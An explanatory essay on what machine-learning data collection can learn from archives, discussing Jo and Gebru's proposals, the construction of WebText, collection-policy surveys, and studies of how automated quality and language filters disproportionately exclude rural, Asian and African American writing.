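# What machine-learning data collection can learn from archives: supervision, provenance and curation at scale

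## Archives, machine-learning datasets and the comparison between them

In machine learning, data collection means gathering the text, images and other material from which a program learns. Much of this material is sociocultural data, which people made or which describes people, unlike measurements of nature. Archives have gathered such material for thousands of years, and archivists have worked out rules for what to take in, how to describe it and who may see it. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo, then at Stanford University, and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, compared the two activities and argued that machine learning should borrow from archival practice. Cushing, Little and Osti, in *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026), call the paper one of the most notable efforts to show what the humanities and social sciences can offer machine learning, partly because it came early. They add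 that the fields that build AI systems still make little use of such research.

### What archives do

A record is a document, image or other trace of human activity that someone keeps as evidence of that activity. The US National Archives gives the example of the cancelled cheque from the 1867 purchase of Alaska. It first served as proof of the purchase, and curators now use it in exhibits about American history.

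The word "archive" can mean an organization that selects, keeps and describes records for future use, or the collection it holds. According to the Society of American Archivists' *What Are Archives?*, archivists assess records, organize them, protect them from damage and theft, and help people use them. An archive's holdings are unique, specialized or rare, so it usually cannot replace a lost letter the way a library replaces a worn-out book.

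Archivists decide what to keep through appraisal, in which they judge whether material is worth keeping against stated criteria. These may include a record's origin, authenticity, completeness, condition and preservation cost, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary of archival terms. In the US federal government, the office that created a record proposes to the National Archives how long to keep it. Only 1–3% of federal records are kept permanently, including executive orders but not receipts for pencils.

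Archivists also follow the principle of archival provenance, keeping and interpreting records in the context of their creation. The working rule, as Daniels (1984) gives it in *Archives and Records Management Resources*, is not to mix one office's records with another's. A historian can learn more from a memo still filed with the letter it answered than from the same memo in a pile sorted by subject.

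### Where training data comes from

A training dataset is the set of examples from which a model learns. For a face recognition system the examples are photographs, and for a language model they are text. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain that this takes a lot of text because most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so a small collection gives poor estimates of which words are likely to come next. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion different three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but many of the sensible ones don't appear even in a whole library.

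Developers first train a general-purpose model on pretraining data, a very large body of material that is mostly web text. They then train it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as answering questions. Stoltz and colleagues note that only the internet made it practical to collect pretraining data at this scale, because so many people had already written blog posts, commented on social media, uploaded digitized books and edited Wikipedia.

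A developer can collect this material with a web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Most developers outside the largest companies instead use someone else's crawl, usually that of Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer. Gil Elbaz founded the organization in 2007 after leaving Google, because he was concerned that Google's hold on data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Supplying AI developers was never the central aim, and for most of the organization's history its main users were researchers in various fields. But the crawl is free, contains more than 9.5 petabytes of data, and saves its users from having to run their own. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens, or units of text, in the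 training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

Developers also use smaller, better-defined sources, such as Wikipedia and the books of Project Gutenberg, but most judge that these do not provide enough text, or varied enough text, for the performance they want. Habit also influences their choice of sources. BigScience, a 2021–2022 research collaboration that wanted more open and multilingual models, included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because leaving it out might have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

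This has not changed much since. In the pretraining data of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 76.1% of the tokens come from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Its developers considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to affect the model at that scale, and they held back small but valuable sources for a later stage. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took roughly 80% of its mix from web data and set each source's share in proportion to its size on disk. An archivist would find it odd to weight a source by how much of it happens to exist.

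Images reach developers by a similar route. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) traces this route for CommonPool, a large public dataset scraped from the web. Common Crawl supplied the pages, the dataset's curators selected and formatted material from them, and Hugging Face hosts the result. The curators used an algorithm to mark which images contain faces. Baack quotes an analysis of computer-vision dataset documentation, which found that dataset practices in that field "value efficiency over care".

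### The scale of supervision

Jo and Gebru made much the same complaint in 2020 and presented it as a scale. One end is what they call laissez-faire collection, which gathers whatever is available with little supervision. Their example is crawling Flickr for photographs to use in face recognition. The other end is interventionist collection, which people steer by stated aims, human judgement and review. They place curatorial archives there, such as the Hoover archives in Stanford, California, which collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. Community archives, which are owned or run by the group whose records they hold, fall in between. The example is Mukurtu, a platform on which Indigenous communities store and label their own material.

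They add that no point on the scale is best in all cases. Critics of community archives, for instance, say that quality declines as the number of contributors grows. A researcher has to decide how much supervision and expertise each project needs.

Curatorial archives sit at the interventionist end of Jo and Gebru's scale, but not all archives are curatorial. Daniels distinguishes archives in the traditional sense, which receive the records of their parent organization by law or internal rule, from manuscript repositories, which buy material or seek donations and so need a collecting policy. Most institutions do some of both. The older idea of an archive was rather passive. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on archives includes a 1975 remark that archival agencies had until recently been "receiving" rather than "collecting" agencies. It also cites the view of Hilary Jenkinson,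 an influential English theorist, that neither archivists nor historians are qualified to decide which records to destroy. A government archive that discards nearly all the records it receives by law does not fit easily anywhere on the scale, because it selects severely but does not look for the people its sources leave out. Jo and Gebru mostly recommend that machine learning adopt the practice of archives that do look for them.

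Developers of language models now discard most of the web documents they crawl. *Olmo 3* kept 9.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, a little under 4%, which is close to the share of federal records that the US National Archives keeps. The two figures are not quite comparable, because many of the discarded web documents were duplicates. Even so, the amount discarded does not distinguish the two practices. *Olmo 3* used programs to apply general rules to billions of pages, whereas archivists judge material against their collection's stated purpose.

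Many machine-learning datasets exist so that a model can match or beat an accuracy score on a defined task, while curatorial archives exist to preserve heritage and memory and to educate. Archivists have tended to care about authenticity, privacy, inclusivity and the rarity of sources. An archive that leaves out whole groups of people may therefore have failed, even though a dataset with the same gap still serves its purpose if it raises the score.

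Jo and Gebru think this difference explains why researchers so often start from whatever source is at hand. They checked the titles of papers accepted at a large 2019 conference on computational linguistics and found at least seven about Twitter, another five about "social media" text and nine more that worked with online news. This evidence is thin, because it counts titles from one conference and gives no total for comparison. But it illustrates what they mean by a source-based dataset, in which the available material determines the research question.

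### Two kinds of bias

Jo and Gebru argue that this matters even to someone who only wants a working model, because data are biased in two ways before anyone collects them. They take the distinction between the two from earlier work on machine learning.

Historical bias is inequality in society itself, which accurate data will reflect. For example, researchers trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, on Google Books and a large corpus of historical American English. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, and the embeddings reproduced stereotypes about Asian people that were present in the texts rather than introduced by faulty sampling.

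Representational bias is a gap between the world and the part of it that exists in digital form. Jo and Gebru write that women in the United Arab Emirates face social stigma against photographing their faces. Photographs of them are therefore scarcer than their share of the population would suggest, which limits what a crawler can collect.

From this they conclude that collectors must intervene before they apply sampling, weighting or other balancing techniques. They state this in one sentence without deriving it, but the reasoning is simple for representational bias. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population and contributes *n* of the *N* items in a dataset. A developer can restore the group to its proper share by giving each of its items the weight *pN/n*. If the group is 10% of the population and contributes 100 items out of 100,000, each item gets a weight of 100, so the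 100 items count as 10,000. If those items came from the group's youngest and most online members, the weighting multiplies that distortion too. If *n* is zero, no weight will help, and the only remedy is to collect more material.

The case is weaker for historical bias. Weighting a dataset to match the world will reproduce the world's inequalities, so someone has to choose a different aim for it. After that, a developer could sometimes meet the aim by reweighting existing material, without collecting anything new. The argument therefore shows that developers must always choose an aim before they balance a dataset, but that they must collect more first only where the material they need is missing or very scarce.

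Intervention does not always work. Jo and Gebru mention that Gestapo officers burned their organization's records at the end of the Second World War, and no collection policy can recover those. Their photograph example raises a different difficulty, because a collector who tried to fill that gap would be asking women for pictures they have social reasons not to take. Jo and Gebru warn more generally that the search for representative data can itself raise questions of informed consent.

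They also warn against assuming that a source is safe because somebody supervised it. Language researchers have made heavy use of news articles, which pass through an editorial board. But the *Wall Street Journal* leans towards business and commerce, and news companies choose their stories to keep readers, without considering what a model might learn from them. On this view, supervision helps only when the supervisor has the dataset's purpose in mind.

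### Five concerns and the proposed remedies

Jo and Gebru group the problems under five headings that researchers studying fairness in machine learning already used. For each, they describe what archives do and suggest a counterpart for machine-learning data collection.

| Concern | Practice in archives | Proposal for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Community archives, where people contribute, label and restrict access to their own records | Outreach programmes to collect under-represented data; crowdsourcing that takes open-ended answers and lets participants mark sensitivity and access |
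| Inclusivity | Public mission statements, with collection policies that follow from them | Mission statements for datasets; datasets that stay open to new contributions |
| Power | Consortia that share holdings and costs | Data consortia in which centres of different sizes share resources and the cost of collection |
| Transparency | Written records of appraisal decisions; common standards of description | Records of what enters and leaves a dataset; review by several people at several levels |
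| Ethics and privacy | Full-time professionals who answer to a code of ethics and can lose their membership for breaching it | Data collection as a full-time career; organizations that set codes and review violations |

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that machine learning already had the beginnings of several of these practices in 2020. Researchers had proposed datasheets, structured documents about how and why someone made a dataset. Companies had published AI principles, and a British institute was working on data trusts for sharing data. Jo and Gebru found that such efforts lacked an institution around them. They call the archival combination of several levels of review with written records "unheard of" in machine-learning data collection.

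A single researcher can write a mission statement or fill in a datasheet, but cannot set up a consortium or a professional body with the standing to expel people. Jo and Gebru's main recommendation is therefore a new specialized subfield within machine learning, which would draw on other disciplines and work on gathering, sharing and annotating data, monitoring ethics and keeping records. They expect individual and collective efforts to reinforce each other, since a code of ethics is easier to apply when an organization outside the project holds the collectors to it. They also look beyond archives, to sociology and psychology for experience with human subjects and to history and anthropology for a sense of context.

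### An argument by analogy, and its limits

Jo and Gebru argue by analogy. They draw on the published literature, the count of conference titles and an interview with archivists at Hoover, which gave them an example of how appraisal proceeds. They also sketch how archival practice would have changed WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They report no experiment, so they did not test whether a model trained on a dataset built by archival methods would be less biased, or what building the dataset would cost. The history of archives can show that a field can sustain archival practices for a long time. Whether those practices would last in machine learning depends on how much they rely on conditions found only in archives, and most of the limits Jo and Gebru concede involve such conditions.

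The most obvious difference is size: machine-learning datasets tend to be larger than archival collections, and full-time staff, documentation and deliberate collection all cost more as a dataset grows. Jo and Gebru leave it to further studies to establish how well the guidelines scale. Datasets have grown since they wrote. WebText held 8 million documents, and the web pool for *Olmo 3* held about 1,200 times as many after filtering. One reviewer spending a minute on each document in that pool would need more than 90,000 working years.

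That sum is a little unfair to archives, because archivists do not read everything one item at a time. They may appraise a whole collection, everything from one creator, or a series of files, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary. The nearest equivalent for a dataset would be to judge each website or publisher, which is still a large job but much smaller than judging each page.

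To address the cost, Jo and Gebru propose a consortium whose members share the expense and avoid collecting the same thing twice. But they admit that large technology companies may not share their datasets in it. Companies fund much of machine learning and sell the results, so they focus on internet users and consumers and have a reason to keep data proprietary. Reducing the cost this way therefore depends on cooperation from the organizations with the most data and the least reason to share it. Jo and Gebru say that this question needs an analysis of business models, which they do not attempt.

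Jo and Gebru also concede that selective collection concentrates power. Whoever selects the material decides what later users will find, and social or political pressure can influence the choice. They reply that having several people review at several levels will spread that power more widely than having a single engineer compile a dataset alone. That seems right, but a committee whose members all share an outlook can repeatedly leave out the same people, as archives have done. By Jo and Gebru's account, traditional archives concentrated on documents of the state and of the governing and social elite, and archivists began to record other lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Expert selection had not prevented the omission because those archivists had not set out to document the lives of ordinary people.

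## Deciding what to collect: mission statements, collection policies and the WebText example

An archive that collects by choice begins with a mission statement that publicly commits it to documenting certain subjects or groups. The Schlesinger Library at Harvard University, one of the two examples Jo and Gebru use, has the mission "to document women's lives from the past and present for the future". The archive then bases a collection policy on this statement, with more specific rules on what to collect, what to leave out and where to look. At the Hoover archives, committees make the decisions at both levels, and curators and processing staff then judge the material itself.

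A collection policy can direct staff towards particular gaps. *Collecting Areas & Donating Materials*, from the archives of Barnard, a women's college in New York, lists the papers of former students as one subject area. Within it, the archivists especially want stories that are not well represented in their holdings, including those of Black and Indigenous alumnae. This gives them some idea which possible donors to contact first.

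The search can take years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A radical archive arrives at Harvard* (2018), a committee at the Schlesinger Library drew up a wish list in 2013 and 2014, with the activist and scholar Angela Davis at the top. The library later hired its first curator for race and ethnicity. The curator met Davis in Oakland and, with two archivists, packed 151 boxes from a storage site, an office and Davis's home.

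Less famous people are harder for archives to find. The Harvard Gazette's *Diversifying Schlesinger's records* (2020) describes an advisory group of Asian American alumnae who suggested names and ways of approaching people. One member, Jeannie Park, pointed out that immigrant women may have kept journals in languages other than English, or lost their papers in wars. Park's mother has almost no photographs from her childhood in Korea. A search of material already online would have missed most of what the group was looking for.

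### Starting from a source or from a subject

Researchers who build datasets from Twitter, Reddit or Yelp text work in the opposite order, starting with the source. The Penn Treebank, for years the standard dataset for labelling parts of speech, uses text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Jo and Gebru object that a model trained on Reddit text will reflect Reddit's users, regardless of what its developers intended.

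A team that starts from a concept, such as wedding ceremonies across cultures, must decide which cultures to include and then find out who has pictures of them. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that this takes more time and money and requires people who know the subject. Their second example of a mission statement comes from Inland Empire Memories, an alliance of Southern Californian libraries, archives and cultural organizations that emphasizes groups missing from the historical record. The library of the University of California, Riverside, brought more than 20 local groups together to discuss the project, and their next step was a working group on structure and funding (UCR Library, 2018). By 2022, the library was asking the public for donations (UCR Library, *Help diversify the Inland Empire’s historical record*).

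An archive can start from a concept and still collect from Twitter. The Harvard Gazette's *Challenge of archiving the #MeToo movement* (2020) reports that the Schlesinger Library collected more than 32 million tweets about the movement against sexual harassment and assault. The librarians could not ask any one person for the movement's papers, so they chose 71 hashtags, including ones that opponents used, such as #MeTooLiars. A steering committee of historians, lawyers and data experts advised them.

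The project also had a written scope, which Kelly described for other web archivists in *#metoo Digital Media Collection*. The collection would run from 2007 onwards and cover all regions of the United States, many industries, and both supporters and critics. Kelly also argued for "crude and quick scoping" of the web pages, which favoured breadth over depth and saved staff time. So a collection can follow a concept while programs do most of the gathering. Collecting by hashtag still could not include women who never posted, and for them the library would have had to go back to letters and interviews.

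### How OpenAI built WebText

Jo and Gebru's detailed example is WebText, the dataset that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced along with GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. To build it, OpenAI's researchers scraped the pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. They used a blocklist to avoid sections of Reddit with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. They also removed Wikipedia pages, which could overlap with the material they used to test the model. The remaining 8 million documents came to about 40 gigabytes of text.

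Radford and colleagues said they wanted a model that could perform many language tasks without separate training for each, so they sought a large dataset that covered many contexts. They treated the upvotes as a sign of quality. WebText worked for this purpose. Given a document and questions about it, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems on one test without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

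Jo and Gebru infer three further motives that OpenAI did not state. The material was public and online, so it was cheap and quick to collect. It was also recent and probably resembled the web text on which researchers would test the model. Machine-learning researchers also knew Reddit well enough that nobody would ask for much justification. None of these motives concerns whose language or interests the dataset would include.

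The method limited WebText to text from public web pages with working links, which excluded most speech and anything available only on paper. WebText also depended on what Reddit users chose to share. A 2013 Pew survey found that US Reddit users were more likely to be male, urban, and in their late teens or twenties. Jo and Gebru add that upvotes are a doubtful measure of quality, partly because bots can cast them.

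The survey describes the people who posted the links, but other people wrote most of the linked pages. Reddit's user base is therefore better evidence of the topics in WebText than of the kind of English in it. A retired farmer's blog could have entered the dataset if enough young men in cities liked it.

### Two mission statements for WebText

Jo and Gebru write a mission statement for WebText as it stood. They describe it as a dataset of web pages linked from Reddit, which OpenAI scraped to gather a large amount of language from many contexts and improve GPT-2. They specify that it is for research, not commercial use. They call it "completely non-interventionist" apart from the upvote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia, and add the aim of enlarging it by continued scraping.

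This statement would have helped someone decide whether to use WebText, but it would not have changed any of the 8 million documents. It is also slightly inaccurate, because it leaves out the blocklist that Jo and Gebru mention a few paragraphs earlier.

Their second mission statement is for a new dataset to complement WebText. The dataset would collect English from groups in the United States who do not regularly contribute to the internet, with a focus on colloquial speech across class, education, age and immigration status. Scraping more links from Reddit could not fulfil this mission.

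The mission statement leads to a collection policy that lists target groups. Most Reddit users are millennials or younger, so collectors should find out where older people's language and interests are recorded. Men are twice as likely as women to use the site, so collectors should check the links for a gender skew. They should also identify regions where few people have or use internet access, and look to rural areas, where people's interests and politics may differ from those of city users. Finally, they should look to immigrant and multi-ethnic neighbourhoods, where they may find non-standard English.

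Jo and Gebru suggest that collectors reach these groups by asking community archives whether they already hold suitable language material. They also suggest sending staff or self-complete kits to rural communities, multi-ethnic neighbourhoods and places with little internet use to record oral histories and interviews. Archives have made records this way before. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Schlesinger held the memoirs of 72 leading Black women from an oral history project, and its staff said that they "help create documentation" as well as collect it.

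Interviews produce little text for a training dataset. At an ordinary pace, a person speaks about 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text. Collectors would need about 8,000 hours of interviews to match 1% of WebText's volume. The interviews would therefore not balance WebText by volume, but a developer could give them extra weight in training or use them to test how well a model handles such speech.

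For this project too, Jo and Gebru want full-time staff who follow a code of ethics. Committees that included subject experts would decide how to handle private information, political extremism and material that targets people by race or gender. Staff would record their decisions, including which sections of Reddit they scraped and the days and times they did so. OpenAI had published none of these details.

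### Whether written policies change collecting

Jo and Gebru wrote one WebText statement for a finished dataset and the other for a dataset that nobody had yet collected, so the two would probably have different effects. But archives that state their aims in advance do not always meet them. Schlesinger's mission was to document women's lives, yet in a 2018 New York Times report (copy kept by the tracking site News Sniffer), its director, Jane Kamensky, described the library's holdings as largely reflecting an upper-middle-class, liberal perspective. The library tried to correct this with the wish list, the new curator and the advisory groups, and also sought material from grass-roots conservative women.

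The best evidence on written collection policies comes from Sauer's *Doing the Best We Can?* (2001), a survey of US manuscript repositories, which choose what to collect. Sauer analysed 78 replies. Of these repositories, 51 had a written policy, but only seven had adopted it when they were founded. The rest wrote theirs later, often after a change of staff. One archivist wrote a mission statement after arriving to find "rather hodge-podge holdings".

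Sauer then asked how repositories used their policies:

| | Written policy | Unwritten policy |
|---|---|---|
| Had cited the policy to decline a collection | 41 of 51 (80%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Had faced pressure to take a collection outside its scope | 28 of 51 (55%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Had refused such a collection, among those under pressure | 13 of 28 (46%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Sauer concludes that a written policy makes a repository somewhat more able to resist pressure. The figures are weak evidence for this, because if two more of the eight repositories with unwritten policies had refused, that group would have had the higher refusal rate. Repositories with written policies were also more likely to be collecting actively, so the policy may not explain the difference. Repositories of both kinds often ignored their policies. Of 33 that explained why, 23 had worried about offending a donor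 and 16 had feared that someone would destroy the collection if they refused it.

The contents of the policies matter more for Jo and Gebru's proposal. Sauer checked each written policy for the 18 elements of a model policy that Phillips (1984) had published in *Developing Collecting Policies for Manuscript Collections*. Subjects and geographical areas appeared in 84% of the policies, but only 18% identified weaknesses in the existing holdings. Most of these archives had therefore written down the limits of their collecting, which helps staff turn material away. Few had written down the gaps they needed to fill, as Jo and Gebru's second statement does.

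Jo and Gebru write that all archives have a guiding mission statement. An archive can have one without a collection policy, and many do. In the Society of American Archivists' *Collection development policy survey* (2017), 80% of 332 respondents had a collection policy. Of those who answered a further question, 37% had posted theirs online, and 27% of institutions had a committee or board to govern collecting. Asked why there was no policy, one respondent wrote, "Uh, I know what I'm doing?" The survey was open to anyone who saw the call, so it may have attracted archivists more interested in policies than most.

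*Strengthening Archives*, a self-assessment checklist from the New York State Archives, asks archivists if they routinely use their policy to decide whether to acquire a collection. The same question works for a dataset, whose developers should be able to name a source they rejected because of their policy, or one they would not have looked for without it.

### Datasets for every purpose

A collection policy works partly by excluding material, which is difficult for a developer who wants a model to answer questions about anything. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares the focus of four well-known pretraining datasets. It describes WebText's focus as large, diverse and high-quality text from the web, The Pile's as high-quality text from more varied domains, and Dolma's as an open and reproducible dataset from diverse sources. These aims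 concern the quality and variety of the text and do not commit the developers to any group of people. The fourth, the multilingual ROOTS corpus, comes closest to an archival mission.

Desai and colleagues argue that the label "general purpose" can make a dataset seem comprehensive when its developers have excluded much, both deliberately and by accident. They want developers to document why and how they chose and excluded data, and suggest asking affected communities to help set the criteria. A datasheet already records why a dataset was made, so their proposal mainly adds an account of the choices that followed.

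A general dataset can still have a mission if the mission specifies whom the dataset should cover. "Spoken English from every age group and region of the United States" guides collectors because they can check which groups are missing, whereas "text on every subject" gives them no guidance. Collectors can also divide the dataset into parts with narrower missions, as Jo and Gebru do with their complementary dataset. Desai and colleagues suggest that models built from separate modules could make smaller, community-driven datasets practical.

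Developers who set such aims often have to compromise on them. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had made datasets with fairness in mind. Their account of a dataset's life, adapted from earlier work, begins with establishing its purpose and what fairness will mean for it. The interviewees found that the available data and the demand for scale soon interfered with these aims. One had wanted to cover more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. Another doubted that people would train models on fair datasets unless these were very large. Two turned to smaller datasets for testing models, where a narrow purpose is easier to defend.

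Dataset makers also have little control over how others copy and reuse their work. OpenAI never released WebText, but other researchers reproduced it as OpenWebText. Developers used that version to train RoBERTa and other language models, and it became part of The Pile. Earlier, academic researchers made BookCorpus for a model that judged whether sentences were similar, and Google then used it to train BERT, a general language model. An archive can go on applying its policy because it keeps its collection, but a line restricting WebText to research would probably not have stopped anyone from using copies for other purposes.

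### Recent datasets with collection policies

Some recent datasets do pass the New York test, at least for rejecting sources. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which built a collection of training text meant to be free of copyright problems, evaluated hundreds of sources under a written legal protocol and selected 16 to begin with. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), by contrast, took 242 billion tokens of text from books that Harvard Library already had. This makes it a source-based dataset in Jo and Gebru's sense, even though librarians had chosen the source's contents. Its developers' stated mission requires them to give heavy weight to reproducibility and sustainability, and this affected how they processed the books. For example, they kept possible duplicates that they could not check by hand.

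The fullest example is the Danish project *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), which sets four rules for a text collection: it must have open licences that others can trace and verify, and it must be reproducible, documented and open to extension. The project started from the public parts of an older collection, Danish Gigaword. Applying the licence rule removed 32 million tokens of Twitter text, 100 million from Common Crawl and a small set of copyrighted film and television subtitles.

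Their inclusion policy also covers text that people or machines derived from other material. They accept human transcriptions, expert translations and scanned books that pass an extra check. To their knowledge, the collection contains no synthetic text, machine translation or automatic transcription. They looked for new sources through public catalogues, social media and personal contacts, and anyone can propose one. When they reject a source for poor quality, they record the reason.

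The result, Danish Dynaword, has 4.8 billion tokens. That is more than four times as many as Danish Gigaword, but far fewer than the roughly 26 billion in a Danish dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Enevoldsen and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equal amounts of text from Dynaword and Gigaword. The Dynaword model predicted unseen Danish text better, by an average of 18% on their measure. Four of the six test sets came from Dynaword's own sources, which probably favoured its model. On the two outside sets, the gain was 14% for news and about 4% for Wikipedia.

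The licence rule also biased Danish Dynaword towards legal documents and left it with little social media text, because its developers could accept only material with clear permission for reuse. The rule did not commit them to documenting any particular group of Danish speakers. To add informal Danish under the same rule, they would have to find people willing to license their messages or conversations, which is similar to the outreach that Jo and Gebru proposed for American English.

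## Selecting and excluding material: archival appraisal and automated filters

Staff use a collection policy to decide where to look, but somebody still has to judge what they find. In April 2019, Jo and Gebru asked archivists at Hoover how they appraise material and recorded a four-level process.

| Level | What staff decide | Who decides | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Which subjects the archive commits itself to | Committee | The public statement |
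| Collection policy | What to collect, what to leave out, where and how to search | Committee | The policy |
| Appraisal | Whether a group of sources is worth collecting | Professional curators | The decision and the evaluation behind it |
| Processing, or micro-appraisal | Whether each folder or document stays | Processing staff | An index and an updated finding aid, the guide that describes the collection to users |

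During appraisal, curators ask whether the material fits the archive's mission statement, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have for future generations. Processing staff then look more closely and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. For example, a curator could accept a box of letters because no other archive documents their author, and processing staff could later remove a folder because it contains a stranger's medical file.

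### What makes a record worth keeping

Archivists have argued about these criteria for decades, and Jo and Gebru name four theorists with different approaches. T. R. Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, wrote in the 1950s that a record can remain valuable after it has served its original purpose, either as evidence of how an organization worked or for the information it holds. Archivists then have to predict what information researchers will want. Hans Booms, a West German archivist, argued in the 1970s that archivists should go by what people thought important when the records were made. F. Gerald Ham, the state archivist of Wisconsin, complained that archivists had followed historians' fashions and left a patchy record. He wanted them to plan their collecting together so that it would represent human experience more broadly. Terry Cook, in Canada, developed macro-appraisal, in which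 archivists decide which government functions and programmes matter most before they open any files.

Some web filters roughly resemble these approaches. The Reddit upvotes behind WebText are a crude version of Booms's test, since they record what some people found worth reading at the time. Blocking whole websites means assessing the source before the document, as in macro-appraisal. Ham's aim is harder to automate, because a filter that scores one document at a time can't detect gaps in the whole collection.

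### Pretraining datasets as informal archives

Desai and colleagues describe pretraining datasets as informal archives. These datasets are stable, named collections that researchers cite and reuse, and their creators decide what material later users can work with. They can also preserve material by accident. C4, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, has been copied so widely that its text is unlikely to disappear, even if the owners of the original pages have since deleted them.

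Desai and colleagues therefore treat filtering as appraisal, although it is mostly automated. For the dataset in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), a program first filtered pages by web address alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words. Later steps removed about half of all documents because they were not in English, about half of the rest for poor quality, and about half of the remainder as duplicates, leaving roughly one document in eight.

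Even the language check involves a judgement about what counts as an English page. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out what their creators did and where they were. They then ran ten language and quality filters on another page from each site. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, while on others the filters had apparently mistaken the names of people, products and places for foreign text. When Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, all four language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores.

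### Quality by resemblance

Quality is hard to define, and OpenAI used examples instead of a definition when it filtered data for GPT-3. Its researchers trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from text they considered good, including Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The classifier then scored each new document by how likely it was to belong with the good examples. OpenAI sampled documents according to these scores, so a low-scoring document was unlikely to enter the dataset but could still be included.

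Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and tested it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers were useful because the writers were all doing much the same job, and because each school's location could be matched with census data. For 968 of the schools, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how the average score varied with local conditions:

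| Difference between schools, other factors equal | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Share of local adults with a degree higher by 10 points | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees, and another is in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. The estimated effects add up to a gap of about 11 points between the schools' average scores, of which 6.9 come from location, 2.4 from education and 2 from home values.

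Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter much more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Some of the gap between rich and poor areas may therefore come from what students there write about.

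The scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter measured how closely a text resembled the kinds of text that developers already used, and OpenAI treated that resemblance as quality.

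Lucy and colleagues also found that quality classifiers filtered largely by topic. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with a version of the GPT-3 filter eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. People in less prestigious occupations fared slightly worse. Some results were unexpected. Individuals' pages generally scored better than those of organizations, which might be expected to have more polished text, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its economic output.

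### Asking a language model to judge

Many recent datasets use "educational" classifiers instead. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, explain how developers build them. A large language model scores a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 against written criteria for educational value. Developers then train a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the large one on the whole crawl would cost too much. They usually keep pages that score at least 3 or 4. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known English dataset, uses this method.

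Developers have adapted the method for other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used a language model to score 100,000 pages for an Arabic dataset. The Arabic classifier in *Fanar* (2025) was about 70% accurate on its validation set, roughly the same as the English original. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) labelled 120,000 pages for educational content and also built classifiers for science and technology content and for toxicity. It avoided asking about overall quality because the idea was "inherently ambiguous" and led the language model to give inconsistent labels.

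Because it uses written criteria, this method is closer to a curator's work than comparing pages with Wikipedia is. But the small model can learn things that aren't in the criteria. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose on all three classifiers they tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's. At a threshold of 3, rewriting moved about 5–7% of the pages from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The large model's labels may also have been too generous. Human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average on 100 pages, which the researchers had chosen partly because rewriting changed their scores greatly.

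*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reached the related conclusion that classifiers that use examples of good text helped because they removed poor material. The text they kept did not closely resemble the good examples, and one classifier had learned to use length as a sign of quality. A developer may therefore get a better model from a filter without knowing exactly what the filter selected.

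These experiments examined style and how the classifiers work, so they don't show whose writing is removed. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question by testing 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is unexpected given the school newspaper results.

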